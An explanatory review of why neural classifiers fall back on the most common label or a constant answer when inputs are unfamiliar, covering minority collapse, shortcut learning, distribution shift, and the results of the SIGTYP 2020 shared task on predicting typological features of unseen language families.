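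Kang and colleagues don't report how common each label was in their datasets, and they don't describe a drift towards one dominant label on any of them. On CIFAR-10, the drift was towards a uniform answer, because the dataset has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, according to *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021). The claim that networks drift towards the dominant label on skewed features is a reasonable inference from the mechanism.

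### When several labels are rare

Skewed labels can also cause trouble on familiar inputs. Fang and colleagues studied networks trained on several common classes and several rare ones. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each class, and the network can only tell two classes apart if their lists differ. When the common classes are large enough compared with the rare ones, the lists for the rare classes become identical, so the network gives all the rare classes the same probability on any given input. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse.

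Networks can stop distinguishing rare classes from one another because the common classes make up nearly all of the average loss, while a standard penalty on large weights limits how far apart all the classes can be. Training uses the available separation on the common classes. The effect appeared first in a simplified mathematical model, and then in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. In one type of network with seven common classes and three rare ones, the rare classes became fully indistinguishable only when each common class had 5,000 times as many images as each rare class on CIFAR-10, and 3,000 times as many on FashionMNIST, which left one or two training images per rare class.

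At an imbalance of 1,000 to 1, the same type of network was already right on only 5.5% of test images from the rare clothing classes, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. It assigned many of these images to common classes. Repeating the rare images during training helped, sometimes greatly. With a different network and five rare classes, it raised accuracy on those classes from 20% to 57%. But repeating them until all classes were the same size never gave the best result.

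Fang and colleagues proved that collapse occurs as the imbalance tends to infinity, and later theorists found the exact threshold. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar cases close together. In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues prove that averaging the loss within each class and then across classes makes the classes evenly separated again. Their proof concerns the best possible fit to the training data, so it doesn't guarantee better predictions for new cases. They also prove that classes with no training examples end up with identical weights, which would apply to values found only in a held-out language family.

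Minority collapse can only happen with at least two rare labels, so it cannot explain failures on yes-or-no features. It could affect word order, where subject–object–verb is 141 times as common as object–subject–verb. That ratio is far below the imbalances at which that network collapsed completely, but the threshold varies with the number of classes and the penalty on weights, and rare classes move closer together even below the threshold.

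### When networks are confidently wrong

Older research found that networks make confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2019 proof by Hein and colleagues about networks that use ReLU, a popular function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is made up of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend for ever. Far enough from the training data, doubling the input roughly doubles the log-odds, because only the constant terms stay the same. Log-odds of 3, or 95% confidence, become about 6, or 99.8%. Scaling the input further can bring the confidence as close to 100% as one likes.

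This is compatible with the drift because the inputs are unfamiliar in different ways. Hein's inputs are unusually large. In most of Kang and colleagues' tests, the inputs have an ordinary size but an unusual pattern, and their theory explicitly limits input size. A signal grows when the input gets larger in a direction the weights respond to, and fades when the input points elsewhere.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) confirmed the danger of large inputs and found a partial remedy in layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size. They proved that infinitely wide networks without it can produce arbitrarily large outputs, while a single such layer keeps the expected output within fixed limits. In small experiments with one input, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the training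 data, and networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off. They need not level off at the training average, so layer normalisation prevents extreme answers but doesn't guarantee cautious ones. The drift doesn't depend on layer normalisation either, since Kang and colleagues saw similar fading with and without it.

Rocha and colleagues tested groups of deep networks on an oscillating mathematical function. The training data and the exact rule together were enough to determine the answer to 56.3% of the queries far from the data, but the networks gave confident wrong answers to those queries.

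Inputs of ordinary size can also produce confident errors if their pattern matches what the weights respond to. Kang and colleagues report that adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network, produced a stronger signal than normal digits and moved the predictions away from the constant. They also report that in a network that estimated age from portraits, blur moved the predictions closer to the constant, but speckled noise moved them further away, towards higher ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

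An unseen language family could have the same effect as the speckled noise. Most typological inputs are yes-or-no answers, so they cannot become unusually large. But a held-out family may be located near a family with a rare trait, or share a few properties with it. If this leads the network to predict the trait confidently but wrongly, its accuracy can fall below the majority baseline.

### Making a network abstain

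If a network's fallback answer is predictable, its designer can choose a loss that makes the fallback cautious. Kang and colleagues tried this with networks that could abstain. A correct label scored 1 point, a wrong label scored -4, and abstaining scored 0. The network learned to predict the reward for each option, and a simple rule picked the option with the highest predicted reward.

Always choosing the same class on CIFAR-10 is right a tenth of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. The constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. As noise made the images less familiar, the network's predicted rewards approached these values and it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because "abstain" is never the correct label in its training data. On four datasets,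 the reward-predicting networks did about as well as ordinary classifiers on familiar images, and their advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

The method would need different point values for a skewed feature. If a share p of the training cases have the majority label, always choosing it scores p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive whenever p is above 80%. At 95% it scores 0.75, so a network that reverts to the best constant response would answer with the majority label instead of abstaining. At that share, abstaining would become the fallback only if a wrong answer lost more than 19 points.

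### Pretrained language models

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that these models, which are trained on a huge body of text, learn which text is likely in a given context, rather than a single average answer. It attributes bland output mostly to product choices, such as settings that favour the likeliest wording.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested what a pretrained model falls back on when a question is unfamiliar. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a Meta model that is small and old by 2026 standards, on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. In one version, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C, while the answers to familiar questions stayed evenly spread. On new unfamiliar questions,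 the first model's predictions approached an even spread, and the second model's approached half B and half C. The models therefore fell back on the mix of answers in the *unfamiliar* fine-tuning examples, not in all of them.

The researchers then used this to get the model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. When they changed the training answers for unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know", the fine-tuned model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead changed the same number of answers on questions chosen regardless of familiarity, the model gave the reply about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

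Training with rewards gave a similar result. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points and abstained when there was no penalty for it.

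## How does relying on label frequency compare with other shortcuts?

A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. The usual reference is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) formally define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the true rule on every training input and has a shorter description than the true rule. In one of their examples, a program has to recognise strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A program trained on those strings can list the two instead of counting, but it will then reject longer strings that qualify, such as 000111.

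Always answering "no" is even shorter, but it isn't a shortcut in this strict sense because it is wrong about 01 and 0011. It is right about the other 29 of the 31 training strings (counting the empty one), and on longer strings it gives the same answers as the list. So a model can fit its training data perfectly and still behave like the majority baseline on everything new if all it has learned about the rare label is which training cases have it.

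### How much of the input a shortcut uses

A model that relies on label frequency alone ignores the input. Some models use a coarse cue, such as the type of question or the hospital that took an X-ray, and answer based on how common each label was for that cue in training. Others rely on a misleading detail, such as the grass in the background of most cow photographs.

Suppose a trait appears in 5% of the training languages and in 10 of the 200 languages in a held-out family. The table shows how four imaginary models might do on that family.

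| What the model relies on | Right departures | Wrong departures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label frequency alone | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| How common the trait was in the same region | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| A property that happened to accompany the trait in training | 2 | 38 | 77% |
| Underlying structure | 8 | 2 | 98% |

The model that relies on label frequency alone ties with the majority baseline, whatever the new family is like. The regional model predicts the trait for all 200 languages because 70% of the training languages in that region had it, so its error depends on how far the new family's rate is from the regional rate. If the regional rate had been 30%, this model would have predicted "no" every time and tied with the baseline, although its probability estimate would still have been six times too high.

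The model that relies on the accidental property predicts the trait for the 40 languages with that property, but only two of them have the trait. It would score very well on a family where the property and the trait still went together. The model that has learned underlying structure also departs from the most common label, but most of those predictions are right.

Complete reliance on label frequency is therefore the safest of the three shortcuts on accuracy, and also the least useful.

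### The most common answer to a type of question

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. The wording of the question often makes the answer predictable. For example, "tennis" is a good guess for a question that starts with "What sport". Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, suspected that models relied on such guesses instead of using the picture. Testing on a random split couldn't show this, because the same answers are common in both the training and test data.

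VQA-CP, where "CP" stands for "changing priors", is a rearranged version of an existing dataset. Questions with the same type, meaning the same first few words, and the same correct answer all went into either training or the test. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Both parts used the same kind of photographs. *MUTANT* (2020), which proposes a training method for this kind of problem, counts 65 question types.

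The table gives accuracy on the original split and on the rearranged one, for the first version of the dataset:

| | Original split | Rearranged split |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 35.1% | 8.4% |
| Network that sees only the question | 48.2% | 20.2% |
| Neural Module Networks | 54.8% | 29.6% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 55.9% | 26.9% |
| Winner of a 2016 competition (MCB) | 61.0% | 34.4% |

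The rule in the first row never gives the correct answer on the rearranged split, but it scores 8.4% instead of zero because the people who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed. The rule lost 27 points, and the four networks each lost between 25 and 29. This is roughly what we would expect if that much of the networks' original scores came from answer frequencies.

The networks did much better on the rearranged split than the rule of giving the most common answer for each question type. That answer is wrong for nearly every test question there, so departing from it can hardly hurt. A coin toss is a more revealing comparison. On yes-or-no questions, the competition winner's accuracy fell from 82% to 38%, while a coin toss would be right about half the time. All the models lost about 70 points of accuracy on questions that begin "Is there a", because the usual answer was "no" in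 training and the correct one was "yes" in the test.

VQA-CP is a much harsher test than a typical unseen group, where the most common label is usually still correct for some cases. But a rule that always gave the opposite of the usual training answer to "Is there a" questions would do very well without using the photographs, so a high score doesn't prove that a model uses them.

Newer models have a similar weakness, although they learn their expectations from huge amounts of text and images instead of one training set. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs or stripes. All five were right every time on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones,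 they were right only 17% of the time on average, and 76% of their answers gave the usual number, such as two legs for a chicken.

Poor counting could explain part of this. Many of the altered pictures differ from the original by one item, so a model that misses one leg of a five-legged dog will also answer "four". But writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by another two to six points. A caption doesn't make legs harder to count, so this drop suggests that the models were relying on prior knowledge. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the familiar answer, although a plain background may also make counting easier.

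### The disease rate of a hospital

Like a question type, a hospital can serve as a cue. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 1.0% from a network in Indiana.

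About 91% of the pneumonia images from Mount Sinai and the NIH came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image therefore gave an AUC of 0.861, without using any medical information from the X-rays. A network could easily learn this shortcut, since one that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both.

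They then trained a network to detect pneumonia, using images from both hospitals:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (unseen) | 0.815 |

The network did no better within Mount Sinai, where it had trained, than in Indiana, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is not clear evidence of a failure to generalise. Its high score on the combined images came largely from ranking one hospital above the other, which is impossible when all the images come from one place. The Indiana estimate is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images.

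To isolate the effect of the disease rates, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied the pneumonia rate at each while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about equally well on new images from them and on images from Indiana. When the disease was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network improved on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This happened regardless of which hospital had the higher rate.

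A network trained at one hospital also kept reflecting that hospital's label frequency when it was tested at another. The researchers plotted actual against predicted risk, which should give a line with a slope of 1 if the predictions are well calibrated. The slope was 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, consistent with predicted risks that were far too high. It was 10.4 for the network trained at the NIH and tested at Mount Sinai, consistent with predictions that were far too low.

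The hospital cue alone would not have changed the most likely label, because both pneumonia rates are below 50%. A model given only the hospital would predict "no pneumonia" every time and match the majority baseline, which is 99% accurate in Indiana. Accuracy would therefore not show that the shortcut improves the ranking and distorts the predicted risks.

Later work found that performance can drop even within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the collection used to train it and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which extended almost a year past the first. These two scores alone don't show whether a shortcut caused the drop.

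### A misleading cue in the input

If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, a classifier may learn to use the background to tell them apart. This makes sense when shape is an unreliable guide to the animal, because the background then adds information. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) asked in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* why it also happens when shape alone would identify every animal.

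Researchers studied simple linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Among the classifiers that get every training case right by a fixed margin, the max-margin classifier has the smallest weights. The researchers observed that a classifier needs larger weights to sort many pictures by shape than to sort a few, perhaps because a larger collection contains more of the difficult pictures. The max-margin classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the background for the many cows on grass and camels on sand, and using shape mainly for the exceptions.

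They proved a lower limit on the resulting weight of the background. Suppose sorting all the pictures by shape needs weights of total size a, and sorting only the exceptions needs weights of size m. If the background has the value +1 or −1, its weight is at least

1 − 2√(m/a).

If a is 25 times m, the background gets a weight of at least 0.6. Moving an animal to the other background then changes the classifier's output by at least 1.2 in the wrong direction, which is enough to misclassify a training picture that the classifier got right by a margin of 1. As exceptions become rarer, m shrinks relative to a, and the weight of the background approaches 1. Nagarajan and his co-authors call this a geometric skew.

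Training adds a second problem, which Nagarajan and colleagues call a statistical skew. If the background agrees with the label in a share p of the training cases, the first training step changes the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p is 95% and zero when p is 50%. Later steps can remove this weight, but they get smaller as the classifier's errors shrink. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's influence relative to shape then falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the influence remaining after 1,000 steps does not halve until about step one million.

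To separate the two effects in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of every image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Repeating an image adds no new difficult cases, so the geometric skew stays at zero. Networks trained on the repeated data still relied more on the cue, for both handwritten digits and the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

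The same kind of imbalance also favours label frequency early in training. Rubruck and colleagues, for example, found an early drift towards the average answer. The proofs don't cover label frequency, because they require a cue with two different values, and a classifier's constant term is the same for every case.

Label frequency and a misleading background can affect accuracy very differently. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the researchers added a coloured line whose colour correlated with the class only in training. When that correlation disappeared, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 73%, still far above the 10% that always predicting the same class scores on ten equally common classes. On a skewed feature, where always predicting the most common label scores 95%, a twelve-point loss would put almost any model below that baseline.

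In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) examined where shortcuts arise inside a network. They trained pairs of image networks in parallel, one on clean pictures and one on pictures with a misleading cue, with some layers shared between them. They found no single layer responsible for the shortcut. The early layers mostly picked up the misleading cue, while the later ones mostly lost features that would have identified the object.

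Yang and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic problems in which an irrelevant part of the written working, such as a value returned by an earlier step, always indicated the answer. A model that could read all the working was at least 99.7% accurate on familiar problems. When the signal no longer matched the answer, accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, depending on the signal, and 70% to 99% of the model's answers followed the signal. A version given only the current step stayed between 86% and 99.7% accurate. The first model's answers changed with the signal, so its errors did not come from defaulting to a common answer.

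### Natural differences between places

Many of these experiments used deliberately misleading data. Koh and colleagues instead collected ten datasets with natural differences between training and test. In one, the task is to name the animal in photographs from motion-activated wildlife cameras. The researchers trained networks on photographs from 243 cameras and tested them on photographs from 48 new ones. There are 182 possible labels, and about 35% of the photographs are labelled "empty" because no animal is visible.

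| | New photographs from the same cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |

On the new cameras, the networks' accuracy fell by four points and their macro F1 by sixteen. Since macro F1 counts rare and common labels equally, the difference suggests that the networks got worse mainly on rare species, but it doesn't show that they answered "empty" instead. Each camera records the same background and much the same animals every day, and Koh and colleagues suspect that the networks learned to expect particular species at particular places. The networks were still about twice as accurate on the new cameras as always answering "empty" would have been.

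Accuracy also depended on which cameras were in the test. On another 32 unseen cameras, the networks had a higher macro F1, 37.4, but an accuracy of only 62.7%. The researchers attribute part of this difference to a smaller share of empty photographs. Giving every label equal weight in training lowered macro F1 on the new cameras from 31.0 to 26.2.

In another of the datasets, label frequency cannot explain why accuracy falls at a new hospital. The dataset consists of small images of tissue from five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to say whether each image contains a tumour. Exactly half of the images in each part of the dataset contain one, so always giving the same answer scores 50% everywhere. Accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the three training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital, probably because hospitals stain their slides differently. When the researchers moved one of the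 test hospital's ten slides into training, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance dropped, so these results don't show how often models fail in new places. The researchers also describe several natural differences that caused no appreciable drop.

In all of these examples, the correct label for a given image is the same everywhere. This is often not true of data in tables. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied census and traffic data, with tasks such as predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. They examined 169 pairs of places or periods where a model trained on one lost more than eight points of accuracy on the other. To find the cause, they compared performance on the kinds of people or trips that both places had in common. A gap that remains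 there can't come from different inputs, so it must come from a changed relation between inputs and labels. This explained most of the loss in at least 80% of the pairs. (The paper gives 80% in its introduction and 87% later.)

A model trained in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and 89% of the loss came from a change in the relation between the inputs and the label. The suspected cause is that the tables lack important variables. A person's age, education and occupation may be the same in both places, but the local economy differs, and it isn't in the table. A model's score where it was trained was also a poor guide to its score in a new place, unless the change was mainly in the inputs.

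A model trained in California can fail in Puerto Rico without using any shortcut. It may have learned the relation between education and income in California perfectly, but that relation may differ in Puerto Rico. Some of these differences may simply be differences in label frequency. If a smaller share of people earn above $50,000 in Puerto Rico at every level of education, the relation has changed, but the model may only need a different constant term.

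*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), a later and larger study by some of the same researchers, covers 7,650 pairs of places. It describes the same main difficulty, that data from one place may reveal little about another, and uses language models to add background knowledge that the tables lack.

### Test sets that hide shortcuts

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score on a new dataset means that a model doesn't rely on shortcuts, as researchers often assume. They compared ten models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a text, all trained on the SQuAD dataset.

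The researchers looked for five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question, or choosing the first name in the text when the question starts with "Who". For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those it can solve and those it can't. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in the model's accuracy from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by average reliance and by their scores on each of several test sets, and used rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

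| Test set | Rank correlation with avoiding shortcuts |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (the models' own dataset) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Ten models make 45 pairs. A correlation of 0.81 means that ranking the models by their TriviaQA scores puts about nine in ten of these pairs in the right order. Ranking them by their NaturalQuestions scores gets little more than half right, which is close to chance. TriviaQA beats SQuAD itself by only two or three pairs, which may be luck, but its lead over NaturalQuestions is much less likely to be. Someone who chose the best model by its score on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could get one that relies on shortcuts 23% more than the best available.

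One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained models on the other datasets, most relied on the same shortcuts as the model trained on SQuAD, or did so more heavily. A shortcut that still works on the new questions can raise the score there. Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on TriviaQA was among the most reliant on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was the best test for them. The researchers suspect that unusual text formats in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also affect the rankings.

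The study didn't include label frequency, which has no direct counterpart when the answer is a phrase from a text. But testing on a held-out group can fail to reveal reliance on label frequency in the same way, if each label is about as common there as in training.

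## What happened when classifiers had to predict features of unseen language groups?

In 2020 SIGTYP, the typology group of the Association for Computational Linguistics, held a competition to fill in missing WALS entries. It was probably the clearest controlled test of prediction for new language groups before large language models. Five teams entered eight systems. The organisers' overview, *SIGTYP 2020 Shared Task*, reports that the best system averaged 75% accuracy and several others did about as well as the majority baseline.

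Of the 149 test languages, 86 came from the six held-out genera: Mayan in Central America, Tucanoan in South America, Madang in New Guinea, Mahakiranti in the Himalayas, Northern Pama-Nyungan in Australia and Nilotic in Africa. The other 63 came from genera that also appear in training. The organisers counted 1,250 training languages after removing the six genera and every language within 1,000 kilometres of a test language from those genera. The teams reported 1,125 in their papers.

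Each test language had between 5% and 95% of its features hidden and the rest visible. A system could therefore use a Mayan language's visible word order to predict where it puts adjectives. It could also use the visible features of the other 16 Mayan test languages, so for some systems the group was not really unseen. Systems may also have had access to languages from the held-out groups before the test. Gutkin and Sproat (2020), in *NEMO*, counted two to six languages from each held-out genus in the training and development data combined. The organisers describe removing all such languages from the training set, so the ones counted may have been in the development data, which are used to tune a system before the test.

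The organisers scored each system by calculating its accuracy on each language, averaging the results within each genus, and then averaging across genera. The eight Tucanoan languages therefore count as much as the 24 Northern Pama-Nyungan ones. The teams' papers instead report the share of all hidden values that a system predicted correctly, which gives more weight to languages with more hidden values.

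The organisers supplied two baselines. The first, which they call the frequency baseline, is the majority baseline applied to each feature separately. The second copies the answer from the most similar language whose answer is known. It measures similarity using 64 numbers per language, a by-product of training a language model on text in many languages.

### How the systems worked

The winning system came from ÚFAL, an institute at Charles University in Prague. *Predicting Typological Features in WALS using Language Embeddings and Conditional Probabilities* (Vastl, Zeman and Rosa, 2020) combines two methods. The simpler one uses implications between features. Languages that put the verb before the object, such as Norwegian, tend to have prepositions, while languages that put the object first, such as Japanese, tend to have postpositions. The linguist Joseph Greenberg described such regularities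 in 1963, but ÚFAL's program derived them from the WALS data.

To predict a hidden feature, the program goes through the language's known features and gives each possible answer a score:

score = P(y | x) × log c × I.

Here P(y | x) is the share of languages with the known value x that also have the answer y, and c is the number of languages with both. I is the mutual information between the two features, which measures how much knowing one narrows down the other. The program picks the answer with the highest single score and ignores the rest of the evidence. Since log 1 is zero, an implication seen in only one language scores zero.

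The factor I, the mutual information between two features, keeps the program from giving a pattern too much weight just because its values are common. One WALS feature, about minor ways of marking negation, has the value "none" in 99% of languages. Languages with that value tend to put the adjective after the noun, but only because languages in general do. Without I, the program could give this pattern a lot of weight, because so many languages have both values. The mutual information between the two features is only 0.004, compared with 0.072 between adjective order and the order of subject, object and verb.

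Even a genuine implication between features may not improve on the majority baseline. Greenberg observed that verb–subject–object languages usually put the adjective after the noun. Of 54 such languages in the training data, 28 put it after the noun, 19 put it before and 7 have no dominant order. But adjective after noun is also the more common order overall, so the implication leads to the same prediction as the baseline.

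ÚFAL's second method is a neural network that represents each language by a list of 512 numbers (an embedding) and learns to tell the values that belong to a language from those that don't. The combined system used the network's answer unless the network's confidence was low and the simpler method's was fairly high. It got 70.8% of the hidden values right, compared with 51.4% for the majority baseline. The simpler method alone got 71.1%, so adding the network didn't improve accuracy on the test languages.

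NEMO, which Gutkin and Sproat built at Google, predicts each feature of a language with ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights. Its inputs are the feature's most common value in the language's genus, in its family and among languages within 2,500 kilometres, along with what the language's other features imply about it.

One of NEMO's implications links having a single word for red and yellow to having a single word for black, green and blue. Of the 54 training languages with an entry on green and blue, 15% have the black-green-blue word. The share is 58% among the 12 that also have a single word for red and yellow, which makes a rare value the best guess for them. But if the published counts all come from the same data, six of the eight languages with the black-green-blue word belong to the Niger-Congo family. This may be another case of Galton's problem, where a pattern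 that looks like a general rule reflects the history of one family.

Jäger (2020), in *Imputing typological values via phylogenetic inference*, used no implications at all. His system, CrossLingference, treats every feature as independent of the others and assumes that languages get their features only from their ancestors. Jäger admits that both assumptions are known to be wrong. He took a family tree of the world's languages, built from lists of 40 basic words, and modelled each feature as changing at random along the branches. If a feature has n possible values, the chance that a language has the same value as an ancestor from a time t earlier is

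P(same value) = (1/n) × [1 + (n − 1)e^(−rt)],

where r is the rate of change. For a feature with two values and rt = 0.5, this is 80%. As t grows it approaches 50%, so a language without close relatives gets something close to an even guess, not the commonest value.

CrossLingference predicts a language's value for a feature by combining the known values of its relatives, with close relatives counting most. For example, it used twelve Uralic languages in the training data to estimate an 86% probability that Udmurt puts the object before the verb, which it does. Fifteen test languages had no match in the tree, so Jäger used the eight geographically nearest languages for those.

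Kumar, Alok and colleagues (2020), in *KMI-Panlingua-IITKGP @SIGTYP2020*, entered three systems under the name Panlingua. The frequency version predicts the most common value in the language's genus. If the genus has no data, it uses the family, and if the family has none, it uses a default value. The statistical version also checks the genera and families of the four nearest languages before using the default. The hybrid version trains a separate classifier for each feature, with the other 179 features among the inputs. It uses only the classifiers that did well on the training data, and applies the statistical version's rules to the remaining features.

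Choudhary and O'Riordan (2020), in *NUIG*, tried a neural network that predicts every feature at once from five inputs: longitude, latitude, and code numbers for genus, family and country. The network doesn't use the test language's visible features, so the part meant to capture correlations between features can't take into account that a language has, say, prepositions. The code number of an unseen genus doesn't help either, because genera with adjacent numbers, such as 40 and 41, need not be similar.

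### Results for each genus

The table gives the average accuracy on the languages of each genus, with the number of test languages in brackets.

| | ÚFAL | NEMO, version 2 | NEMO, version 1 | CrossLingference | Panlingua, statistical | Panlingua, hybrid | Panlingua, frequency | NUIG | Majority baseline | Nearest-neighbour baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucanoan (8) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
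| Madang (9) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Mahakiranti (13) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Nilotic (15) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Mayan (17) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| N. Pama-Nyungan (24) | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
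| Other genera (63) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

ÚFAL scored between 0.71 and 0.80 on the six held-out genera, about the same as on the others. ÚFAL, CrossLingference and both versions of NEMO beat the majority baseline in all six.

NUIG was less accurate than the majority baseline in four of the six unseen language groups, equally accurate in Tucanoan and more accurate in Madang. Across all hidden values, NUIG got 48.7% right and the baseline got 51.4%. Choudhary and O'Riordan describe this as "at par", which is fair because the organisers found no significant overall difference among NUIG, the majority baseline and the three Panlingua systems.

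On Mayan, the majority baseline scored 0.41 and beat four of the eight submissions: NUIG and all three versions of Panlingua. The organisers write that it beat the majority of systems, which is true only if their nearest-neighbour baseline counts as a system. Panlingua's rules copy values from related and neighbouring languages, so they can depart from the most common value without any evidence from the language itself. This copying helped in the other five genera, where the Panlingua systems beat the baseline by 1 to 20 points, but on Mayan they scored 7 to 10 points below it. Predictions for the 17 Mayan languages tend to be right or wrong together because the languages are closely related, so the Mayan result is closer to one piece of evidence than to 17.

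Whether a system used implications or only group cues doesn't fully explain whether it beat the majority baseline. CrossLingference used no implications and still beat the baseline everywhere. Panlingua's hybrid had the language's other features as inputs but lost to the baseline on Mayan. It also did worse overall than the statistical version, getting 56.2% of hidden values right compared with 60.7%.

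CrossLingference did well because its group cue could use labels from the test languages' own groups. Jäger used all the known values in the test data, so when his system predicted a hidden value for one Mayan language, it often had values of the same feature for others. This fits what Bjerva, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues found earlier, that even a few labels from a held-out branch help greatly.

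The hybrid's problem was probably noise. Kumar and colleagues point out that some features have many values and few examples of each. The feature for action nominal constructions, for example, has nine values. They also treated every missing entry as an absent feature, which probably made things worse because most entries in the database are missing. And they chose which classifiers to keep by testing them on the training data, where a classifier can score well just by memorising the examples.

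ÚFAL and the second version of NEMO also learned from the visible features of other test languages. NEMO's first version did not, so comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of the effect. Averaged over the six held-out genera, the first version scored 0.71 and the second 0.72, while the majority baseline scored 0.48. Most of NEMO's lead over the baseline must therefore have another source, most likely each language's own visible features, although the few leftover relatives in the development data may have contributed.

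The majority baseline was competitive with systems that were given only a language's location and group and had few or no labels from that group. It did clearly worse than systems that used the language's own features or its relatives' known values well.

### Features where the common value was wrong

Gutkin and Sproat list the features on which NEMO gained and lost most against the majority baseline. Three of the five largest gains concern word order:

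| Feature | Test languages | Majority baseline | NEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of object and verb | 38 | 26% | 89% |
| Order of adposition and noun phrase | 27 | 26% | 89% |
| Relation between object–verb order and adjective–noun order | 35 | 14% | 86% |
| Person marking on adpositions | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| Obligatory possessive inflection | 6 | 100% | 50% |

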